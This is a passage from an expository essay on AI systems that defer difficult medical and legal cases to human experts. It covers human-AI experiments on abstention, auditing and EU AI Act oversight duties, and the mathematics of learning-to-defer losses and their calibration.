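An earlier experiment was more favourable to deferral. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 online participants whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. The model had deferred all 80 photographs, but the participants weren't told this. They saw a quarter of the photographs with a note that the model had deferred, a quarter with the model's prediction, a quarter with both, and a quarter with neither. Accuracy was 61.9% with the note alone and 58.4% with neither.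 Bondi and colleagues think the note may have led people to expect a difficult image and concentrate harder. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy on average. When participants saw a wrong prediction without the note, they were right only 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

The two experiments differ in many ways, including the participants' expertise, but the way abstentions appeared may be especially important. In the wildlife task, the model either gave an answer or didn't. The clinicians saw predictions for some conditions but not for another, which made it easier to read something into the missing prediction. A hospital therefore can't assume that announcing an abstention will help just because it helped in a simpler task.

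Abstaining can also affect how people treat later advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 participants eight personal finance questions. Participants answered each question, saw the AI's response and could change their answer. One group received advice every time. The other learned that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and the AI withheld advice on two of the middle questions. On the last two questions, both groups received sound advice.

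The 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest accepted this advice in 53.3% of responses if they had experienced abstentions, compared with 38.2% if they had not. Everyone else accepted it in 68.1% and 73.4% of responses respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The abstentions seem to have kept confident users from losing interest. On questions they had initially answered wrongly, their acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the session when the AI always gave advice, but rose slightly from 60.6% to 67.2% when it sometimes abstained. They also reported less mental effort with the abstaining AI, but this accounted for only about 2 percentage points of the increase in acceptance.

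Accepting more advice was good here because the advice was sound, but the result also counts against premise 4. Wolczynski and colleagues chose the abstentions at random and kept the quality of the advice the same in both groups, so users could learn nothing about the AI's reliability from an abstention. Their reliance changed anyway, depending on how skilled they thought they were. Their actual accuracy made no detectable difference. If the advice had been worse, the same abstentions might have led confident users to accept more bad advice.

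A system can display its uncertainty instead of abstaining, and leave the decision to the person. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with the help of a model's predictions and uncertainty scores. They agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong. This shows that over-reliance can persist when people see an uncertainty score, but five experts are too few to establish how much the score reduces it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that people using a language model often treated displayed uncertainty as a general cue rather than as a measure of how likely the answer was to be right. Some of those who checked nothing said this was because they trusted the AI.

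Even trust that closely matches an AI's reliability may not improve decisions, because knowing when the AI is likely to be wrong helps only people who can find a better answer themselves. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which showing the AI's confidence made people's trust better match its reliability but did not improve their performance.

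Most of this evidence comes from people who still made the final decision in every case. Under full deferral, no one reviews the cases the model decides. Instead, hospital managers or court officials agree in advance to rely on the model for those cases, and these experiments didn't study such people.

### Cases the model keeps

If a program openly passes on difficult cases, staff may come to regard the remaining ones as certified safe. The design encourages this attitude. Punzi, Setzu and colleagues observe in *Towards synergistic Human-AI collaboration in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* that the human in current deferring systems is expected to "blindly accept" every prediction the model makes instead of deferring. But a good rejector keeps a case when the model is likely to do at least as well as the expert, and the model can still be wrong. In the invented clinic, the model made 21 errors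 on the 700 cases it kept, where the expert would have made 40. Keeping those cases reduced errors, but 21 patients still received a wrong answer.

Experiments have barely tested whether people make this mistake. Wolczynski and colleagues checked whether abstentions made the remaining advice seem more credible to confident users. With abstentions, these users' confidence in the AI's recommendations was less than 3 points higher on a 100-point scale, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. But participants could still inspect and reject each recommendation, so the result is weak evidence about staff who never see the cases the AI does not defer.

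In principle, a clinic can answer this objection by auditing the cases the model decides itself. It can send a random sample of them to an expert, without revealing that the model has already decided them, and let the model decide fewer cases if the audit finds too many errors. This would give the clinic a measured error rate instead of a vague impression of safety.

Auditing for rare errors requires large samples. Suppose a screening clinic wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the exams its program clears contain a cancer. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding no cancers in a random sample of n cleared exams would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% at about 3,000 exams, so the clinic would have to recheck that many and find no cancers. The radiologist rechecking them would also miss some cancers, as single readers did in Leibig and colleagues' archive,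 so the clinic would need to track later diagnoses too.

An average can also hide a dangerous error rate in a small group. *OmniMed-Jev* cites research in which uneven calibration made abstention harmful for under-represented conditions even though overall calibration error looked small. A random sample would contain few of these patients, so auditors would have to sample them more heavily. Courts also have a problem with selective labels, because when a model keeps a case and decides to detain the defendant, nobody can observe whether that person would have committed a crime if released.

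### Who answers for a decision

An audit protects people only if someone has a duty to act on it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out human oversight duties for systems the Act classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026. Providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They can build in the necessary measures or specify measures for the deployer, such as a hospital, to carry out.

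The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse an output and stop the system safely. Article 14 names automation bias and requires that the system enable overseers to remain aware of it. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and context of use.

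Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to review every case. The one explicit exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A deferring system could therefore plausibly comply if trained staff monitor its performance and can switch it off. But the power to override an output "in any particular situation" is of little use if nobody looks at the mammogram. The share of cases the system may decide alone will depend on how regulators interpret the requirement that oversight be "appropriate and proportionate".

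In healthcare, the high-risk category includes systems that triage emergency patients and AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body, as most diagnostic software does. In justice, it includes systems that help judges research and interpret facts or law, and certain police tools for assessing evidence or a person's risk of offending. None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists individually, including those in courts, policing and emergency triage, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

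*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's duty to enable awareness of automation bias is hard to enforce. It also criticises the Act for focusing on providers when both the system's design and the context of its use contribute to the bias. A provider can warn about over-reliance, but it can't control how many cases a hospital expects each radiologist to read in an hour.

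Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, raises a more fundamental objection in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policy documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Most of the evidence he reviewed suggested that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. He argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security, make it acceptable for governments to use faulty algorithms, and let vendors and agencies shift the blame for the resulting harm to low-level staff. A Ford School summary of Green's comments (2025) adds that oversight fails partly because overseers have many cases to review and little time. If he is right, an organisation could satisfy premise 5 on paper by naming someone who has no real control over the decisions.

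People do sometimes catch an algorithm's mistakes. Bondi and colleagues cite a study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova of a child maltreatment hotline, where staff were influenced by a risk score but still recognised many of its errors. They also cite an experiment by Green and Chen on lending and pretrial detention, in which people did not properly account for how well the model performed. Oversight may therefore work in some settings and not in others. This supports Green's demand for evidence, but not a blanket claim that people can't oversee algorithms.

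One could also reply that rules such as Article 14 already account for automation bias, but making people aware of a bias may not protect them from it. *OmniMed-Jev* cites a study in which biased or overconfident AI output made clinicians less accurate even after AI-literacy training.

Deferral offers a third response, since it gives overseers fewer cases and more time for each one. This addresses Green's point about workload, but only for deferred cases. Green's own proposal is more helpful. He wants agencies to justify in writing why they should use an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their planned oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm. A deferring system could meet this standard if the agency published its team accuracy and audit results. The agency could then defend the division of labour as a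 whole without claiming that a person had checked every decision.

It is still unclear who should be responsible when the program clears a mammogram, nobody opens it, and the woman has cancer. The radiologist on duty can't explain a decision she never made. The manufacturer should answer for defects, but the program may have worked as specified, with a known miss rate. By choosing the program and accepting its cut-offs, the hospital decided in advance that exams like this one would go unread. It had the most control over that choice, so the case for holding it responsible is strongest. It could meet that responsibility by appointing someone to approve the cut-offs and read the audits, with the authority to reduce coverage. A court might divide legal liability differently.

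Unread cases also raise a legal issue. Green notes that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". A case the model decides alone fits this description much better than one a person decides with the model's advice. Sending other patients' exams to a radiologist adds no human judgement to the exams she never receives.

Responsibility for the policy as a whole may be enough in screening, where a hospital can explain why it accepted a certain miss rate and what it does to keep the rate low. It is less adequate in a criminal court, where a defendant can reasonably expect a decision that responds to his own circumstances and reasons he can challenge. A judge who has never seen his file can't provide these. A court could limit the problem by letting the model make only decisions in the defendant's favour, such as release before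 trial, and sending every possible detention to a judge. But if someone the model released then committed a violent crime, the victim would also want to know who had made the decision.

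## How a system learns when to defer

Premise 1 of the argument for trust was that a deferring system can tell which cases the expert would handle better. Its ability to do this depends on the information its rejector uses. The earliest rejectors used only the model's confidence. Learning to defer adds records of the expert's answers, so the rejector can compare the model with the expert.

### Abstaining when confidence is low

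The idea of letting a machine decline to answer goes back to early work on reading printed characters. Chow (1957) treated character reading as a problem in statistical decision theory. The designer assigns a loss to each kind of error, to rejection, and to correct reading, and looks for the system with the lowest expected loss.

In the simplest version, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and a fixed amount c for abstaining. If the model's most likely answer has a probability p of being right, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − p. Under Chow's rule, the model should abstain whenever p is below 1 − c, because the expected penalty for answering is then greater than c. For instance, if the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the model should answer only when it is at least 80% confident.

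The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) explains that the penalty for abstaining has to lie between the penalty for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. Otherwise the model would always answer or always abstain. The range is narrower with only two classes, because the more likely class has a probability of at least 50%. If a right answer has a penalty of 0 and a wrong one has a penalty of 1, the model will never abstain when the penalty for abstaining is 0.5 or more.

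Chow's rule doesn't need exact probabilities, only whether each one is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of an 80% threshold, where it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

Chow returned to the subject in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which shows how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rate alone. Suppose that raising the threshold from 80% to 81% makes a machine reject 1,000 more characters. Its confidence in those characters was between 80% and 81%, so it would have misread about 195 of them. Adding up the errors for each such step from the current threshold to 100% gives the number that remain, without anyone checking the readings. The calculation is accurate only if the probabilities are. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds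 for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class, which would let a designer set higher thresholds for the classes on which a model is overconfident.

A fixed penalty for abstaining makes sense when a clerk can easily read every character the machine rejects, but less sense when rejected images go to a radiologist, who may also find some of them difficult.

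### Counting the expert's errors

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed cost with the expert's own errors and called the result learning to defer. They assume that the expert is a "black box" whom the designer can't retrain and who may have information that the model lacks. Their objective adds up the following quantity over all cases:

(1 − s) × (model's loss) + s × (expert's loss + γ)

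Here s is 1 if the system defers the case and 0 if the model decides it, and γ is an optional penalty for each deferral. The loss measures how wrong an answer is. If the expert's loss were the same on every case, the second part would be constant and the objective would match that of learning to reject. So a system that follows Chow's rule behaves as if the expert were equally good on every case.

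Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment but should still decide these cases, because the doctor is even worse at them.

When the loss is a simple count of errors, the best rule is easy to derive. Let r be 1 if the rejector defers a case and 0 if not, and let c be the cost of asking the expert. The deferral loss is the average over all cases of

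(1 − r) × (1 if the model is wrong, otherwise 0) + r × (c + 1 if the expert is wrong, otherwise c)

Each case contributes separately to this average, so making the cheaper choice in every case gives the lowest total. Consider all the cases that look the same to the model. If the model is right on a share p(model) of them, keeping one has an expected cost of 1 − p(model). If the expert is right on a share p(expert), deferring one has an expected cost of 1 − p(expert) + c. Deferring is therefore at least as cheap when

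p(expert) − c ≥ p(model)

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved this in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* for the case where consulting the expert carries no penalty, and noted that a penalty is easy to add. The expert may have information about a case that the model lacks. The rejector doesn't have that information either, so it can only use the expert's average accuracy on cases that look like this one.

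A hypothetical set of 1,000 chest X-rays shows how this rule differs from Chow's. The X-rays fall into three groups, and in each group the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

| X-rays | Model right | Radiologist right | Defer if confidence is below 85% | Defer if the radiologist is more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 97% | 94% | Model decides | Model decides |
| 200 | 80% | 88% | Radiologist decides | Radiologist decides |
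| 100 | 60% | 55% | Radiologist decides | Model decides |
| Team accuracy | 89.9% alone | 88.9% alone | 91.0% | 91.5% |

The confidence rule defers 300 X-rays and the comparison rule defers 200, but the comparison rule gets five more right. The confidence rule's extra 100 deferrals take up the radiologist's time and make the results worse. Moving the threshold wouldn't help, because any threshold that defers the group at 80% also defers the group at 60%.

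These figures exclude any penalty for consultation. With a penalty of 0.10, ten consultations are as bad as one error. Deferring the 200 X-rays in the middle group prevents 16 errors but adds a penalty equivalent to 20, so the model should classify them itself. It was already classifying all the others, so the system no longer defers anything. In this example, deferral is worthwhile only if the penalty is less than 0.08 per consultation.

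A hospital may also want to weigh an expert's errors differently from the burden of consulting the expert. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) allows for this by applying one penalty when the expert makes an error and another for every consultation, whatever its result.

### Simulated judges and doctors

Madras and colleagues had no suitable records of real judges' or doctors' decisions, so they trained a separate neural network to act as the expert and gave it information that they withheld from the model. They used two real datasets, COMPAS and Heritage Health. The news organisation ProPublica had published the COMPAS data after investigating a commercial score of defendants' risk of reoffending. The Heritage Health data covered patients' tests, prescriptions and insurance claims.

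| | COMPAS | Heritage Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the system predicts | Whether a defendant reoffends | Whether a patient's Charlson Index, a measure of serious illness, is above zero |
| Groups compared for fairness | Black and non-Black defendants | Patients over and under 70 |
| Extra information for the expert | Whether the defendant reoffended violently | The patient's main condition |
| Model's error rate | 29% | 21% |
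| Simulated expert's error rate | 24% | 16% |

They measured unfairness by averaging two differences between the groups, one in false positive rates and one in false negative rates. Adding this measure to the training loss let them train a system to give up some accuracy to treat the groups more equally.

Madras and colleagues simulated three experts. The error rates in the table belong to the first, which was accurate but had no training in fairness. The second was highly biased because they had rewarded it for treating the groups differently. The third was inconsistent. To create it, they took an expert with extra information and reversed its answers 30% of the time for younger defendants or for male patients, which made it less accurate overall than the model.

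The inconsistent expert is the clearest test of whether a rejector can learn where someone is weak. Systems that learned to defer were more accurate than those that learned to reject at a fixed cost, whatever share of cases they deferred. They deferred more of the older defendants and female patients, whom the expert judged reliably, and fewer of the others. The best of them also outperformed both the model and the expert, so it was worth keeping an expert who was worse than the model on average. Accuracy did not fall for the groups where it was lowest.

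With the accurate expert, learning to defer gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness than learning to reject. Most of the benefit was in fairness, since the expert was already accurate. With the biased expert, the systems deferred less often, usually on fewer than 20% of cases, and deferred cases from the two groups at different rates to counteract the bias.

These results support premise 1 only under favourable conditions. In the COMPAS experiment, the expert knew which defendants later reoffended violently, and so already knew that those defendants had reoffended. No judge could know this in advance. The inconsistent expert's weakness also depended on a single attribute in the data. A rejector can't learn to avoid a real judge's errors if they depend on something the data don't record, such as how a defendant speaks in court.

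The fairness results don't hold for every deferring system either. Mozannar and Sontag studied the detection of hateful and offensive tweets with a simulated expert who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. The false alarm rate differed between the two kinds of tweet by 0.226 for the model alone and by 0.03 for the expert alone. When a rejector compared the model's confidence with the expert's, the difference for the whole system was 0.449, about twice the model's. With a different expert, who was less accurate on the other tweets, the system's difference fell to 0.151. Mozannar and Sontag's own method was not significantly fairer. An agency therefore has to measure fairness for the combined system, which can be unfair even if the model and the expert are each fair on their own.

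### Training with a substitute loss

A neural network learns by changing its weights in small steps, each in a direction that reduces the loss. This doesn't work for the deferral loss because that loss counts errors, and a small change in the weights usually changes none of the decisions. The loss then stays the same, so there is no way to tell which direction is better. Occasionally a change reverses a decision and the loss jumps. The loss is also not convex, so a search can get stuck at a point that is better than its surroundings but not the best overall.

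Researchers therefore train the system on a surrogate, a smooth loss that is easier to minimise. A surrogate is useful only if minimising it also leads to good deferral decisions. Rayan and Tewari give the formal condition, known as consistency. Let R be the expected deferral loss of a system and R* the lowest possible value, and let S and S* be the same quantities for the surrogate. The surrogate is consistent if, for any sequence of systems,

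S − S* → 0 implies R − R* → 0

The method in *Predict Responsibly* doesn't meet this condition. When Mozannar and Sontag extended it to more than two classes and tried it on a set of everyday images, the system never deferred. During training, the loss for the model's answers approached zero while the loss for the expert's answers stayed constant, so keeping the case always appeared to give a lower loss than deferring.

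Mozannar and Sontag's own surrogate treats deferral as an additional class. If there are K possible diagnoses, the network produces K + 1 scores, one for each diagnosis and one for deferring. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers q that add up to 1. It does this by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. For a training case whose true diagnosis is y, the loss is

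−log q(y) − A × log q(defer)

where A is 1 if the expert diagnosed the case correctly and 0 if not.

The first term is the standard loss for training a classifier. It is small when q(y) is close to 1, so it encourages the network to give the true diagnosis a high score. The second term does the same for deferring, but only on cases that the expert got right. On those cases, the two terms compete because the scores add up to 1, so increasing q(defer) leaves less for the diagnosis. On cases that the expert got wrong, the second term disappears, and anything the network assigns to deferring only makes the first term larger.

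This competition leads to the comparison rule. Averaged over many cases that look the same, the loss is a sum of logarithms in which the weight on each diagnosis is its probability, p(k), and the weight on deferring is p(expert). Such a sum is smallest when the q values are proportional to the weights. The weights on the diagnoses add up to 1, so the total weight is 1 + p(expert), and the best values are

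q(k) = p(k) ÷ (1 + p(expert))

q(defer) = p(expert) ÷ (1 + p(expert))

Both have the same denominator, so q(defer) is the largest value exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the model. If each X-ray in the earlier example has two possible diagnoses, a perfectly trained network would give these values:

| X-rays | Model's preferred diagnosis | Other diagnosis | Defer | Decision |
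|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.500 | 0.015 | 0.485 | Model decides |
| 200 | 0.426 | 0.106 | 0.468 | Radiologist decides |
| 100 | 0.387 | 0.258 | 0.355 | Model decides |

To include a cost of asking, Mozannar and Sontag use a more general loss, which weights each option by how far its cost falls below the highest cost for that case. Suppose asking costs 0.10. If the radiologist is right, the true diagnosis has a weight of 1 and deferring has a weight of 0.9. If she is wrong, deferring has the highest cost, 1.1, so its weight is zero, while the true diagnosis has a weight of 1.1 and the false one 0.1. In the middle group of X-rays, the average weight is 0.792 for deferring and 0.812 for the model's preferred diagnosis, so the system correctly diagnoses these X-rays itself.

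### What consistency leaves open

Consistency describes what happens in the limit of infinite data, and Rayan and Tewari point out that it guarantees nothing about a finite sample. Two consistent methods can therefore give very different results to a hospital with limited data. Another consistent way to build a rejector is to train one model to make the diagnosis and a second to predict whether the expert will be right, and then defer to whichever is more confident. Mozannar and Sontag compared this method with their own on images of ten kinds of object, with a simulated expert who always recognised five kinds and guessed at the others. With 2,000 training images, their method was right on 70.12% of test images and the alternative on 62.33%, although both would reach the best rule with enough data.

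The guarantee also assumes that the system can represent any rule, whereas a real model can represent only some. Mozannar and Sontag note that when a classifier has to separate two classes with a straight line, training on a convex surrogate can lead to an arbitrarily high error rate unless some line separates the classes perfectly. A different guarantee, realizable consistency, applies to a limited set of models. If the set contains a system that makes no errors, training will find one that makes almost none. The surrogate based on *Predict Responsibly* has this property even though it lacks the usual kind of consistency. But hardly any problems in medicine and criminal justice have an error-free solution, so this guarantee rarely applies.

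Mozannar and Sontag also derived a limit on how much worse a system trained on a given number of cases is likely to be than the best available system. Part of this limit depends on how many training cases the expert got wrong. If a radiologist is wrong on 5% of 2,000 X-rays, the rejector has only 100 examples of her mistakes to learn from. Mozannar and Sontag conclude that learning to defer probably needs more data than learning to reject.

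The softmax loss can also imply impossible probabilities before it reaches its minimum. By the formula above, the expert's chance of being right equals q(defer) ÷ (1 − q(defer)), so if a network trained on limited data gives q(defer) a value of 0.6, the result is 150%. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, list miscalibration among the problems that later versions of the loss were meant to correct. They also note that most of this work assumes that the expert's accuracy never changes.

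### Training the model and rejector together or separately

Mozannar and Sontag's loss trains the model and the rejector together, so the model can specialize in the cases it will keep. They illustrate this with two groups of cases and a model that can only separate classes with a straight line. The expert is always right about the larger group, whose classes no line can separate. A line could separate the classes in the smaller group well. A model trained on both groups ends up with a compromise that probably does badly on each. If it can leave the larger group to the expert, it can fit the smaller one.

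In 200 simulations of a similar situation, joint training was on average 6.39 percentage points more accurate than training the parts separately and comparing their confidence (95% confidence interval 3.71 to 9.06). But this gain appeared only when Mozannar and Sontag removed the cases the expert had got right from the first term of the loss, so that the model was not trained to classify them. When they included these cases at full weight, joint training was no better than separate training, and the proof of consistency covers only this version.

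They also tested joint training on everyday images that online workers had labelled. The workers alone were right 95.22% of the time. Team accuracy was 95.09% when the model was trained separately and deferral was decided by comparing confidence, and 96.29% with joint training. But the jointly trained system deferred about 48% of the images, while the separately trained one deferred about 21%. The experiment did not penalize deferrals, and the ranking might have been different if it had counted the workers' time.

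Concentrating on some cases also makes a model worse at the rest. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, argue that such a model is useless as an adviser on the cases it defers, because it never properly learned them. It also can't take over if the experts become unavailable. Suppose that joint training raises the model's accuracy on the 100 hardest X-rays from 60% to 66%, but lowers it from 80% to 60% on the 200 that the system defers to a radiologist. When she is present, the team gets 921 of 1,000 right instead of 915. When she is away, the model decides every case and gets 865 right instead of 899. Joint training is then better only if she is available more than 85% of the time.

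Joint training is also difficult because it normally requires the expert's answer to every training case. In fraud detection, an example Leitão and colleagues describe, analysts might review only the most difficult 5% of purchases. Mozannar and Sontag suggest predicting the missing answers from the available ones, as they did in the experiment with online workers. But this can fail when the reviewed cases differ systematically from the others, as they do wherever staff already concentrate on difficult cases. The same problem arises when a hospital wants to update a deferring system already in use, because experts have answered only the deferred cases, which are not a random sample.

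The alternative is to finish the model first and then train a rejector for it, as in CoDoC, a system designed for hospitals. Rayan and Tewari take this approach. Their rejector produces a number r for each decision and defers if r is zero or more. One version of their surrogate is

(model's loss) × log(1 + e^(−r)) + (cost of deferring) × log(1 + e^r)

The first part becomes small when r is large and positive, so the model's errors push r upwards. The second part becomes small when r is large and negative, so the expert's errors and the cost of asking push r downwards. The two balance on average when r equals the logarithm of the model's expected loss divided by the expected cost of deferring. For the middle group of X-rays, the expected loss is 0.20 and the expected cost of deferring is 0.12, so r is about 0.51 and the system defers. For the hardest group, they are 0.40 and 0.45, so r is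 about −0.12 and the model decides the case.

Training a rejector in this way leaves the original model unchanged, so the model can still advise the radiologist or take over when she is away. This is also the only practical option if a hospital has bought its model from a company that doesn't allow retraining. However, the model can't specialise, so the system misses any gain from joint training. The trade-off seems worthwhile for a clinic or court that can't guarantee an expert will always be available.

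### Several experts with limited time

With more than one expert, the rejector has to choose whom to ask as well as whether to ask. Extending the earlier rule, the system subtracts the cost of asking each expert from that expert's chance of being right on the case, then picks the highest score. The model is scored the same way, but with no cost. Suppose the hospital in the X-ray example also has a chest specialist who is right on 90% of the middle group and 75% of the hardest group. Asking her costs 0.06, while asking the general radiologist costs 0.02. For the middle group, the system picks the general radiologist, who scores 0.86 to the specialist's 0.84. For the hardest group, it picks the specialist, who scores 0.69, compared with 0.60 for the model and 0.53 for the general radiologist. If the model keeps the 700 easy X-rays, the team gets 930 of 1,000 right.

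Training such a system is harder than stating the rule. In *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) report that an early method by Hemmer and colleagues (2022) for training a model with a team of experts was not consistent. Verma and colleagues supplied consistent losses the following year. Data remains a problem because these methods generally need every expert's answer to every training case. Leitão and colleagues point out that a team of n analysts gets through only one nth as many cases if they all review the same ones. Rayan and Tewari also cite findings that accuracy tends to level off as the number of experts grows.

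The rule also decides each case separately, as if the expert had unlimited time. Suppose the radiologist in the original example can read only 100 of the 1,000 X-rays. A hospital that sent her the 100 on which the model is least confident would get 894 right, five fewer than the model alone. It should send her the cases where she improves most on the model's accuracy. These are all in the middle group, and sending her 100 of them would give 907 right answers.

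One way to limit deferrals is to raise the penalty for each one until the total fits the expert's available time. The system then defers only the cases where the expert's help is worth most. X-rays arrive throughout the day, however, so the hospital can't rank them all before it starts. It would have to set the penalty using data from earlier days and adjust it if the queue became too long.

When several experts have limited time, the best expert for a case may not be the right one to ask. Suppose one analyst is right on 98% of easy cases and 95% of hard ones, and another on 96% and 60%. A system that looks at each case separately sends both kinds to the first analyst. But if there is one case of each kind and she has time for only one, she should take the hard one. The two analysts then get an expected 1.91 cases right, compared with 1.58 if she takes the easy one. Leitão and colleagues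 called this problem a blind spot of learning to defer in 2022. Among the methods that have since addressed it, Bary and colleagues mention DeCCaF, a 2024 system that assigns cases within each expert's capacity and treats some errors as worse than others. They also mention a 2025 method that controls workload during training and can handle missing expert answers.

### Deferring without a trained rejector

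Bary and colleagues use conformal prediction instead of training a rejector. This procedure produces prediction sets, the lists of possible answers described earlier. It starts with cases whose true answers are known and uses the model to score how unusual each true answer is. It then chooses a cut-off that, for example, 95% of these true answers meet. For a new case, the list includes every answer that meets the cut-off. The lists will contain the true answer about 95% of the time only if the new cases resemble the earlier ones.

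If the list contains a single answer, the system accepts it. If it contains several, the system defers to whichever expert is best at telling those answers apart. Suppose the list for a skin lesion consists of "melanoma" and "harmless mole". The system looks up each dermatologist's past cases in which both the true diagnosis and her own were on this list, and calculates how often she was right. It would choose a dermatologist who was right on 36 of 40 such cases over one who was right on 28 of 40, even if the second was more accurate across all skin conditions.

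The method from Bary and colleagues needs much less data from experts than trained methods do. It used 840 labels from each expert on a collection of skin images with seven types of lesion, while the trained methods used 8,000. On everyday images, it used 1,500 and they used 50,000. It outperformed all the trained methods on the skin images with two of the three models tested. On the everyday images its accuracy was similar to theirs, though trained methods became preferable under some conditions. A hospital can also add or remove an expert without retraining anything, which helps considerably where staff change often. However, the nine experts for the skin images were simulated, with accuracies from 14% to 80%, so the method still needs testing with real dermatologists.

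The method's main weakness, which it shares with Chow's rule, is that it uses only the model's uncertainty to decide whether to defer. It considers the experts only when choosing among them. In the X-ray example, it could send the radiologist the hardest group even though she is less accurate on it than the model. Bary and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing the target rate, such as 95%, that gives the highest team accuracy on a separate set of cases. But a single target rate can't correct for a group in which the model is uncertain but still more accurate than the experts.

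When it scores experts, the method also ignores past cases in which an expert gave an answer that wasn't on the list. A dermatologist who mistakes half of all melanomas for a third condition could therefore get a perfect score for distinguishing melanomas from moles.

The 95% guarantee applies to all the lists together, not specifically to the cases the model keeps. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 lists contain a single answer and 45 of these answers are wrong, while 5 of the 500 longer lists omit the true answer. Overall, 95% of the lists contain the true answer, but the model is wrong on 9% of the cases that no expert will see.

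## What the system can know about the expert

Under the comparison rule, a system defers a case when the expert is more likely to be right than the model. The rejector must therefore estimate how accurate she is on similar cases. This estimate can be wrong because of the loss used in training, because she knows things that aren't in the data, because the data include too few of her answers, or because she has changed since giving them.

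### Estimating the expert's accuracy

The softmax loss estimates the expert's chance of being right as q(defer) ÷ (1 − q(defer)), which exceeds 100% whenever q(defer) is above one half. This is most likely to happen with good experts. If an expert is right 98% of the time, the correct value of q(defer) is 0.495, and a network that overshoots by 0.01 gives an estimate of 102%.

Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, measured how often a system's estimate of an expert's accuracy exceeds 100%. They used a standard set of small images in ten classes and a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the others. The estimate exceeded 100% on 39.4% of the test images. After they capped these at 100%, the estimates still differed from the expert's observed accuracy by an average of 7.58 percentage points. A user would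 have seen many images marked as having no risk of expert error, although the expert was never more than 75% reliable.

A system can defer correctly despite such estimates, because it only has to rank its options. Suppose the expert is always right and the model can only guess between two diagnoses. The ideal softmax values are then 0.25 for each diagnosis and 0.5 for deferring. Verma and Nalisnick suspect that training often settles on a value for deferring close to 1 instead, which seems intuitive when the expert is so clearly superior. The system still makes good decisions, but its values imply impossible probabilities. This matters when a radiologist has time for only some of the cases, because the hospital then has to know how much she would improve on the model in each one.

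Verma and Nalisnick's remedy is a one-vs-all loss, which treats each option as a separate yes-or-no question. The network still produces a score for each diagnosis and one for deferring, but each score g becomes a probability on its own, through the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−g)). The deferral score contributes the following to the loss:

log(1 + e^(−g)) if the expert was right

log(1 + e^g) if the expert was wrong

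Over many cases that look the same, the average loss is smallest when the estimated probability equals the share of cases the expert got right. For a radiologist who is right on 88% of a group of X-rays, the best score is about 1.99, which the formula converts back into 88%. The estimate can never exceed 100%, and Verma and Nalisnick prove that the loss is still consistent. However, the probabilities of the diagnoses no longer add up to 1, so the system gives a usable probability only for the most likely diagnosis.

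On the same images, the one-vs-all loss reduced the average error in the estimates from 7.58 to 3.01 points. Verma and Nalisnick also tried it on 10,015 images of skin lesions. The expert was a neural network that received details such as the patient's age and sex as well as the images, and it was right 74% of the time. The one-vs-all estimates of its error rate were again much closer to the truth than the softmax estimates, and team accuracy did not fall.

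Softmax itself turned out not to be the cause. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, prove that the problem affects any loss in this family that treats deferring as just one more class. The probabilities of the diagnoses have to add up to 1 because exactly one diagnosis is correct, whereas the expert's accuracy is a separate quantity that can take any value from 0 to 1. Their version applies softmax to the diagnoses alone. For the expert, it uses

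a(defer) ÷ [a(defer) + sum of a(k) over every diagnosis except the top-scoring one]

where a is the constant e raised to the power of the score. The probability of the top diagnosis has the same form, with its own a in place of a(defer). The two probabilities are therefore equal exactly when the two scores are equal, and the higher score still marks the better choice.

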